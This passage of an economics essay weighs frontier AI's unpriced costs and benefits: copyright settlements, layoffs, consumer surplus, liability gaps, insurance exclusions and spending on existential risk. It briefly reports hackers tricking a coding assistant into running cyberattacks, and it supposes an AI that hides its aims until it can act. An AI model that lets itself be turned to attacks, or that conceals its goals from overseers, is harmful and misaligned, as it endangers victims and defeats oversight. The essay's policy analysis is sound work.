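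If training on books requires permission, a developer that doesn't pay for it gets an explicit subsidy at authors' expense. But training may be fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In that case the developer owed nothing, and the books are a lawful free input.

Whether AI developers owe copyright holders for using their work has so far depended on the case. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, by which time authors and publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books (AP, 2026). The judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's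 $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026).

The $3,000 per book is a poor guide to the price of training data because it settled a claim about piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought the books and trained on them without a license. At $30 a copy, 482,000 books would have cost about $14 million, so the company paid roughly a hundred times what it had saved on them. But it had downloaded millions of books, and the settlement doesn't cover them all.

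Meta won a similar case the same month, mainly because the authors suing it had little evidence of lost sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both rulings depended on the facts before the court, and that the US Copyright Office expects some training, but not all, to qualify as fair use.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the case concerned 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), calls it "an ordinary copyright case" and stresses that ROSS wanted to compete directly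 with Westlaw.

Rights holders hope courts will apply the Third Circuit's fair use reasoning in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS to generative AI. Madigan (2026) argues for this in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to protect the headnotes at all. The judges said that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

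A bigger decision is pending in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein will rule on claims by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports 56 briefs from outsiders, including one for the plaintiffs that the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined. The US government supports OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. US law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, so the minimum would be $8.1 billion if every one counted separately. Because such damages are partly punitive, they are an unreliable measure of the license fees that publishers missed. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight more AI copyright suits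 in that month.

Whatever the courts decide, an unpaid license fee is a transfer from authors to developers. Society as a whole loses only if people write less, or worse, as a result. Suppose a chatbot summarizes a newspaper's investigation so well that nobody visits the newspaper's site. The paper loses advertising revenue and readers save time, which is mostly a pecuniary effect. If the paper then closes its investigative desk, everybody who benefited from honest local government loses something, including people who never read the paper. Nobody seems to have measured this external cost.

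Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in its brief that it considers the training behind ChatGPT probably fair, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. Reproducing pages is also much more likely than training to take readers away from the source, so it probably causes most of the economic harm.

Some people are paid to produce training data, but poorly. Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, who described low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic material (*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, 2026). Low pay may well be unjust, but it is not an externality, because the workers are party to the contract. If a worker develops trauma from the material and a public clinic treats it, the cost to the clinic is an externality.

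### When does a lost job become an external cost?

Suppose an employer replaces a worker paid $60,000 a year with an AI service that costs $18,000. The employer gains $42,000, or its customers do if competition forces prices down. If the worker finds another job at $50,000, she loses $10,000, and society is $32,000 better off. Her loss is real, and a decent government might compensate her for it, but it is a pecuniary externality because it comes through the price of labor.

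The result changes if she can't find work. She then loses $60,000, which is $18,000 more than the employer gains. The employer compared the price of the AI service with her wage, but employing her cost society only what she could have produced elsewhere, which was nothing. The longer displaced workers stay idle, the more of their lost pay is a loss to society.

Taxpayers also bear part of the cost when AI replaces staff. Faivre and Cen discuss the payroll tax that governments lose. In the United States, employer and employee together pay 15.3 percent, or $9,180 on a $60,000 wage. If the worker is unemployed for six months and then earns $50,000 a year, the government loses about $5,400 in payroll tax in the first year. Unemployment benefits of $400 a week would add $10,400, bringing the public cost to about $15,800.

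Several effects reduce that figure. States charge employers a higher unemployment-insurance rate after layoffs, which recovers part of the benefits. Lower payroll contributions can also reduce the worker's later pension. If the employer keeps its entire $42,000 saving as profit, federal corporate tax at 21 percent brings in about $8,800 a year. If competition passes the saving on to customers instead, the Treasury collects much less.

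Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that layoffs do further harm by destroying demand. Displaced workers spend less, so one company's layoffs reduce its rivals' sales as well as its own. In their model,

> demand lost per job = wage × share of lost pay not replaced × share of income that workers spend in the industry

In one illustration, AI does a job for 30 percent of the wage, new jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of lost pay, and workers spend half their income in the industry. Automating a $60,000 job then saves the employer $42,000 and reduces the industry's sales by $21,000. If seven equal firms share the market, the employer loses $3,000 of those sales and its rivals lose $18,000.

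Each additional job is harder to automate, so the firms eventually stop. They automate 65 percent of jobs when acting separately, but would stop at 35 percent if they could agree to maximize their joint profit. A tax of $18,000 per automated job would make each firm choose 35 percent without an agreement. A universal basic income would not change the firms' choice, because it adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automates.

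Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the excess automation a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that nobody else gains, and say that it harms both workers and owners. That conclusion is too strong for the basic version of their model, in which firms produce as much as before but charge less, so buyers pay $21,000 less for the same goods. The calculation adds up profits and wages but leaves out this saving. Seven firms that limit automation to protect their joint profit act much like a cartel.

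Most of the lost demand in that version is therefore another price effect. It would become a real loss if the fall in spending left other workers and factories idle, as in a recession. Central banks can often prevent that by cutting interest rates, but perhaps not if layoffs come very fast. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that the problem persists when owners spend some of their profits in the same industry. This makes their result more robust, but their total of gains and losses still leaves out the buyers.

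If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, each firm's automation increases its rivals' sales, and the best policy in the model is a subsidy rather than a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider that unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of pay.

None of these costs obviously belongs in a developer's account. The employer decides whether to lay somebody off, so the cost of lost tax or idle workers fits better in the employer's account. An analyst who charges it to employers shouldn't also charge it to OpenAI.

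### What is a chatbot worth to its users?

The largest benefit anyone has measured is consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they do pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking a representative sample of American AI users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The shares who refused each amount form a demand curve.

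In March 2026, with 1,908 usable responses, half of users would have given up the tools for about $11.40. The average was much higher, at $124.50. The yearly total is

> $124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the July 2026 figure at $183 billion, with more users but a slightly lower value per user than in March.

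A minority of users account for most of this value. Twelve percent refused even $500, and the calculation counts them at exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Their true contribution could be higher. If every user valued the tools at the median, the total would be only $16 billion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may also answer differently when no money changes hands. People might want more than twelve times as much money to give up AI for a year as they would for a month, so the bias could go in either direction. For frontier AI, a more serious problem is that the question was about losing every AI tool. Somebody who lost only the newest model could still use last year's, so the surplus from frontier development is an unknown fraction of the $172 billion.

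Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024, when four large providers had about $7 billion of American revenue. The gap fits the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that innovators kept only around 3 percent of the total value of major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

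Much of the other 97 percent of the value goes to paying customers, who are party to the transaction, so society does not owe AI companies for that share. The same applies to somebody who uses a chatbot for free. The company chose to charge nothing, perhaps hoping to sell a subscription later, and if the service costs more than it earns, investors are subsidizing the user.

Consumer surplus still matters for research. A company decides whether to develop a model based on its own expected profit, so it may abandon a project that customers would have valued at many times the cost. This is a reason to support research, but it does little to justify making each hour of computing cheaper, because the last hour a customer buys is worth roughly what they pay for it.

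Knowledge that rivals copy is a clearer external benefit. Google researchers published the transformer design, and OpenAI built its models on it without paying. Only the new value and the saved effort count as benefits. If a rival copies a technique that would have cost $300 million to rediscover, society saves $300 million. Any business the rival then takes from the inventor doesn't count, because it is a transfer from one company to another.

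Wilson and colleagues list better flood and wildfire forecasts, advances in predicting protein shapes, earlier detection of disease and more personalized treatment among the benefits of large-scale data. A free flood warning is an external benefit because it helps people who never bought anything. But if a drug company pays for a model and patents the resulting drug, the drug's price reflects much of the benefit until the patent expires. Many of the best-known results come from specialized systems such as AlphaFold, so frontier AI gets credit for them only to the extent that frontier research made them possible.

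### Why a benefit does not cancel a harm

The efficient price subtracts external benefits from external costs. But a developer whose research does more good than its pollution does harm should still pay for the pollution, because it can change how much it pollutes without changing how much knowledge it produces. Paying nothing would be right if every hour of computing produced the same pollution and the same knowledge.

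In the earlier invented example, an hour of computing does 50 cents of harm and produces 60 cents of free knowledge. A government could pay developers the net benefit of 10 cents an hour, or charge them for the harm and pay them for the knowledge separately.

| Developer | Harm per hour | Free knowledge per hour | Under one net payment | Under separate prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power, publishes its research | $0.50 | $0.60 | Receives $0.10 | Receives $0.10 |
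| Gas power, publishes nothing | $0.50 | $0.00 | Receives $0.10 | Pays $0.50 |
| Clean power, publishes its research | $0.00 | $0.60 | Receives $0.10 | Receives $0.60 |

If clean power costs 20 cents an hour more, no developer buys it under the net payment, because the payment stays the same. Under separate prices, a developer who spends the extra 20 cents avoids a 50-cent charge. Publishing also earns 60 cents under separate prices and nothing under the net payment.

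A reasonable objection is that governments may charge developers for the harm but never pay them for the knowledge. An industry that already does too little research would then do even less. How much less depends on how developers respond. If they mostly switch to cleaner power, the charge reduces pollution with little loss of research. If they can only cut back on computing, a lower charge may be justified until governments pay for the knowledge.

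Developers already get some public support, which could be described as payment for the knowledge they spread. A credit for research spending fits that description fairly well. The sales-tax exemption does not, because it saves a company the same amount on a server whether or not the work done on it helps anyone else.

Adding all gains and losses together is right when the choice is all or nothing, such as whether a country would be better off without AI. Consumer surplus, profits and external benefits then count in full, while tax breaks and license fees mostly cancel out because they are transfers. Muller estimated that pollution from American AI caused $3.7 billion in damage in 2025. The $172 billion in consumer surplus is far larger, and even the $16 billion figure based on the median exceeds the damage. A complete total would also include the cost of idle workers, the lives that medical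 AI saves and the risk of catastrophe.

Governments usually have to decide about the next data center or the next model, so they need to compare the extra benefit with the extra harm. If last year's models would still give users 90 percent of the $172 billion annual benefit, the newest ones add about $17 billion a year, and that amount has to outweigh the harm from building and running them.

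## Who pays when an AI system causes an accident?

A government can tax the exhaust from a gas turbine while the turbine runs. Accidents are harder to charge for in advance, because nobody knows which ones will happen. Courts mostly wait until someone gets hurt and then make the responsible company pay. This liability puts a price on risk, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it.

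Suppose a flaw in an AI tool for hospitals injures ten patients a year at a cost of $1 million each, and the developer could remove the flaw for $5 million a year. If every patient sues and wins, the flaw costs the developer $10 million, so it fixes the flaw. If only four in ten win, the flaw costs it $4 million, so it leaves the flaw in place. The other six patients bear $6 million in losses, which is an implicit subsidy to the developer.

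### How harm escapes a lawsuit

A victim normally has to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Both are hard to prove for a program whose answers vary and whose workings nobody fully understands. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI over features they say it designed "to foster psychological dependency." They have to persuade a court that the chatbot contributed to his death, though it need not be the only cause. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that after a cyberattack it can be hard to tell whether AI was involved.

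Plaintiffs sometimes win. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million. But about $200 million of that was punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If a chatbot's errors cost ten million people $10 each, the total is $100 million, but no lawyer will take a $10 case. Class actions help when the victims were all harmed in much the same way. American courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the sales a shop loses when its bank's computers go down. An AI developer could therefore owe little for a cyberattack on banks and ports that did enormous damage, even if it could afford to pay.

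Some harm comes from deliberate misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers, who it believes worked for the Chinese state, had tricked its coding tool into attacking roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that by Anthropic's count, AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Victims can't realistically collect from such hackers. They could sue the developer, but courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of responsibility unless the company should have foreseen it. That defense gets weaker as developers publish more reports of misuse. Even if it fails, many states make each defendant pay only for its own share of the blame, so if a jury assigns 70 percent to the hackers, the victims can collect only the remaining 30 percent of their damages.

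### When the damage is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. If an accident would do harm H, the company has assets A, and the yearly chance of the accident is p, then

> risk the company faces = p × the smaller of H and A
>
> unpriced risk = p × (H − A) (zero if A covers H)

To illustrate the problem, the policy analyst Dean Ball imagined a criminal using an Anthropic model to carry out a $5 trillion cyberattack. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), valued Anthropic at $800 billion. The damage would be about six times that, so a lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt the company. He concluded that "there is little incentive" to avoid catastrophes if avoiding them is costly today. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the passage and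 adds a probability of 1 in 10,000. The table applies that probability to several valuations of the company.

| Most the company can lose | Risk it faces | Unpriced risk |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $40 million | $460 million |
| $800 billion | $80 million | $420 million |
| $965 billion | $96.5 million | $403.5 million |
| $2 trillion | $200 million | $300 million |

Baker uses $400 billion because much of a company's value is goodwill, which would vanish before the company had paid out the full $800 billion. The $965 billion figure is Anthropic's valuation in June, from Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). By September, Anthropic's planned share listing could have valued it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

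A rising share price narrows the gap because the owners have more to lose, but it does much less for the victims. Nobody would pay $2 trillion for a company that had just caused a $5 trillion disaster, and lenders with a claim on its data centers would collect before the victims did. A rich company can also recreate the problem by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

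A judgment-proof company also favors precautions that make an accident less likely over those that limit the damage, even when limiting the damage would help society more. Halving the chance of the attack halves the company's expected loss. Reducing the damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion saves society $3 trillion, but it saves a company worth $800 billion nothing, because the company goes bankrupt either way.

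Baker thinks "little incentive" is too vague and estimates how much the company would spend on safety. His figures imply that each $20 million spent makes the attack ten times less likely. A company with $400 billion to lose would spend $13.3 million, leaving about $109 million of expected damage. The best amount for society is $35.2 million, which would leave $8.7 million. The company would therefore underspend by only about $22 million, even though the unpriced risk before any safety spending is $460 million. These two amounts would be closer if precautions were less effective.

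### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurance lets victims collect more than a company owns, but the biggest developers can't buy much of it. Carrier Management (2025) summarizes a report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure significantly lower. Even $300 million would pay only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, or 0.006 percent of the damage in Ball's example. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own and fund itself, which would set money aside for claims but add no outside money.

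Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk," according to Asianet Newsable. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than twice that. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and the claims come from a single flaw, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive.

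Insurers are also withdrawing cover from businesses that merely use AI. Most liability policies used to cover AI losses by default because they didn't mention them, which lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026, the organization that drafts standard American policy wording issued optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (such as libel), another removes only the advertising injury cover, and the third applies to products a company has sold and work it has finished.

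PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damages from general liability policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* also names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley. Berkley's exclusion is the broadest. It rules out any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, and it applies to policies that protect directors and professionals from lawsuits, according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

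Regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests for AI exclusions, but approval only allows an insurer to add the exclusion to a policy and doesn't require it. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts 2,369 exclusion records in force by August and finds no product from ordinary state-licensed insurers that replaces the excluded coverage.

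A few specialist insurers sell AI cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. It attributes the shortage mainly to three problems: insurers don't know how often losses will occur, they don't know how large losses could get, and they can't see which models a customer runs or how it controls them.

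Premiums for such policies would be only a limited guide to catastrophic risk. If a $50 million policy costs $1 million a year, the insurer presumably thinks the chance of a full payout is below 2 percent. But the insurer pays the same $50 million whether the damage is $50 million or $5 trillion, so it has no reason to work out how likely the larger loss is.

Cyber insurance is about two decades older than AI insurance and still covers little of the damage from cybercrime. Carrier Management (2026) reports that insurers pay out tens of billions of dollars, compared with an often-cited $10.5 trillion in worldwide losses. That estimate is hard to believe, since it is nearly a tenth of world GDP, but even $1 trillion in losses would far exceed the payouts.

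Insurance exclusions don't always increase the unpriced harm. A rich company that loses its coverage may take more care because it has to pay for accidents itself, but a small contractor may be unable to pay. Developers' contracts often limit what they owe business customers, which CSIS says pushes the remaining risk onto those customers and then onto consumers. An injured person may therefore find it easiest to sue the contractor, even though it is the company least able to pay.

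### What the law requires

In the United States, ordinary state law on negligence and defective products still governs most claims. The newer AI laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties capped at $1 million per violation, regardless of the damage. Another California law, AB 316, helps victims directly by preventing defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

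New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators dropped its requirement for outside audits after the industry objected, according to the digest X-Risk Daily. In Illinois, OpenAI first supported SB 3444, which critics said offered developers near-total protection from liability in exchange for minimal disclosure. OpenAI then switched its support to SB 315, which has since passed and requires annual outside audits.

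Some bills before Congress would expand AI developers' liability, while others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems under federal product liability rules. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models work and a professional, such as a doctor, was using them. A third bill, GAAIA, would require developers to hire licensed auditors. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, its audits are stronger than those in Illinois because auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate as well as whether it follows its own plan. An unfavorable audit could help a victim prove carelessness, but it wouldn't increase the developer's ability to pay damages.

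The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Victims have to prove a defect but not carelessness, and a court can presume the defect or its link to the injury if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive sets no overall limit on damages, but it excludes purely financial losses, and companies can't claim for damage to their business property. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Neither the directive nor the California and New York laws require a developer to hold enough money or insurance to pay for a catastrophe.

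### What a liability cap was worth to nuclear power

The United States has dealt with uninsurable accidents before. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per nuclear plant, and companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government coverage and capped total liability at $560 million.

Congress later replaced the government's money with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each reactor's owner now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at roughly $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to around $16 billion. Above that, owners owe nothing, and the Act only commits Congress to decide what to do. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at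 an American power reactor, cost insurers about $71 million.

The cap is worth what a reactor's owner would otherwise have to pay, on average, for damage above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) estimated this at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked the calculation and got about $2.3 million for the later period. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000. For a large reactor that produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, $22 million is 0.28 cents per kilowatt-hour and $2.3 million is 0.03 cents.

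The estimates vary so much because researchers have to extrapolate from insurers' premiums, which reflect the risk of fairly small accidents, to accidents that no insurer has ever covered. In a hypothetical case, the yearly chance of damage above $500 million is 1 in 10,000, the cap is $16 billion, and the worst possible accident costs $500 billion. The average damage above the cap then depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger.

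| An accident ten times as large is | Average damage above the cap, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| About 3 times rarer | $2.6 million |
| 10 times rarer | $172,000 |
| About 32 times rarer | $15,000 |

The chance of a $500 million accident is the same in all three rows, but the first estimate is more than 170 times the last. AI has even less accident history to extrapolate from.

The size of the subsidy also depends on what victims would receive without the Act. If a reactor's owner has $5 billion of assets, bankruptcy would limit what it pays to less than the cap even without the Act, and the pool gives victims more than they would otherwise get. Japan sets no limit on nuclear liability, but the Fukushima disaster cost far more than the plant's owner could pay. By 2016, the government estimated the total cost at about $190 billion, and it had to supply much of the compensation money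 itself.

An AI pool would be much smaller relative to the possible damage. If five developers each pledged $20 billion, the pool would total $100 billion, or 2 percent of the loss in Ball's example. The pledges would still give each developer a reason to object if a rival took reckless risks.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Ordinary damages leave developers paying nothing for that risk, according to *Noema*, because they compensate only the people who were hurt, and nobody can collect from a developer after an uninsurable catastrophe.

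The simplest version of the calculation is

> punitive damages per near miss = unpriced risk ÷ chance of a near miss

In Ball's example, the unpriced risk for an $800 billion company is $420 million a year. If the yearly chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the punitive damages should be $42 billion. The company can pay that, so it faces the full risk in advance. But if near misses are only as likely as the catastrophe, the damages would be $4.2 trillion, and the company is judgment-proof again. The method works here only if a near miss is at least five times as likely as the catastrophe.

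Some of the worst accidents may come with no warning. An AI system that hides its aims until it can achieve them would produce few near misses. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the chance of a large one. A jury would have to decide whether the precautions that would have prevented a small accident would also have made a disaster less likely, which would be difficult.

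American law is another obstacle. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, says that current law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss caused $50 million of harm, punitive damages of $42 billion would be 840 times the compensation. Weil therefore proposes allowing larger punitive awards and imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence.

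Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a stopgap until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core problem of developers imposing risks on other people. Weil's argument is good for accidents whose damages a developer can pay. For larger accidents, liability needs legal changes at least as ambitious as regulation, so van der Merwe and colleagues have the better case until those changes happen.

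### Compulsory insurance and a government insurer

Most American drivers have to carry liability insurance, and governments could require the same of AI developers. Weil would add this requirement to the punitive damages and raise the minimum coverage as a model's capabilities become more dangerous, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

If a developer has insurance cover C, the unpriced risk falls to p × (H − A − C). For a startup with $5 billion of assets that could cause $20 billion of harm, a $10 billion policy cuts the uncovered loss from $15 billion to $5 billion. In Ball's example, the same policy reduces the unpriced risk only from $420 million to $419 million.

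An insurer could do more good by inspecting its customers. But insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care once somebody else pays for its accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, safety conditions and risk-based premiums outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

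Trout wants an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Competing insurers may underprice risk to win business. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to insist on high standards. The mandate would also ban pure captives, through which a developer insures itself, because they provide no outside scrutiny. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, adds that much of the benefit of a company's safety research goes to its rivals, so a shared insurer could fund research that no single developer would.

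A mutual run by the largest developers could also set terms that keep out new rivals, so a regulator would have to supervise it. Cyber insurance gives another reason for doubt, since CSIS says that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify its customers' security. An insurance mandate would also act as a ban if no insurer would sell the required cover.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Buyers earn a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bond's price would reflect what investors think of the risk, which might help insurers and regulators. But the catastrophe bond market is worth well under $100 billion, so it couldn't pay for most of a $5 trillion loss.

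Trout's earlier paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a government insurer for losses that no private insurer can cover. Every developer would have to join and pay a fee based on its risk, and the government would promise to pay for catastrophic damage. To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. It would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted, to encourage honesty when nobody can check the answers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

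The fee is essential, because a free guarantee would turn an implicit subsidy into an explicit one. Taxpayers would cover losses above a developer's assets, and the developer would have no more reason than before to prevent them. CSIS also recommends preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modeled partly on Price-Anderson. The backstop would reduce the subsidy only if developers paid for it in proportion to the risk they create.

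Governments often find it hard to charge enough for the insurance they provide. The federal flood insurance program has sold many policies for less than their expected cost, partly because Congress limits how fast premiums can rise. Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt in 2017, and the program still owes the Treasury more than $20 billion. Flood losses can be estimated from decades of claims data. A government that insured AI developers would have much less certain estimates, and would have to defend them against companies that would benefit greatly from lower ones.

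## How large would the charge for catastrophic risk be?

To charge developers for the risk of catastrophe, a government must first put a price on that risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with what people would pay to stay alive. At the usual $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). The payment would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so it can reasonably exceed a year's income. Jones suggests that spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year could be appropriate if the danger comes within 10 to 20 years.

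Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. The comparison is loose, as Jones admits, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that Covid's deaths and the cost of fighting it were much clearer than the danger from AI and how much spending could reduce it.

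### What the spending buys

A risk can be worth $100,000 to remove and still not justify spending $100,000, because the money may not remove it. Jones therefore builds a model in which some of the risk is beyond anyone's control and spending gradually reduces the rest:

> remaining risk = unremovable risk + removable risk × (1 − share removed by one year's GDP)^(years' worth of GDP spent)

In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year window. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Over ten years that adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

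| Change to the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
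| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Spending falls if the money is much less effective than in the baseline, because it buys too little, and also if it is much more effective, because less is needed. A longer window lowers the yearly share because society can spread the spending over more years.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. It was zero when the risk was tiny or when spending hardly reduced it, so that even the first dollar saved less than a dollar's worth of lives. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, but the best amount was still zero in 12.8 percent of the runs.

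### The baseline result looks too high

Some of Jones's numbers are inconsistent. He estimates that eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP, so eliminating two-thirds of it is worth about 40 percent. Yet the spending that achieves this reduction, 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, totals 158 percent of one year's GDP, about four times the benefit.

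The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. In the model, ten years of spending reduce the risk, but the benefit is compared with only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years are counted and the other assumptions stay the same, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. The 15.8 percent figure then applies to a risk of 10 percent, and the best level for a risk of 5 percent is 8.3 percent.

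Those higher risks are worth considering. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Anyone who accepts those estimates can still use the model to justify very large spending. A 1 percent risk is enough only if spending reduces risk much more effectively than the baseline assumes. For example, if spending a year's GDP removed 99 percent of the removable risk, the optimal amount to spend at a 1 percent risk would be about 2 percent of GDP a year.

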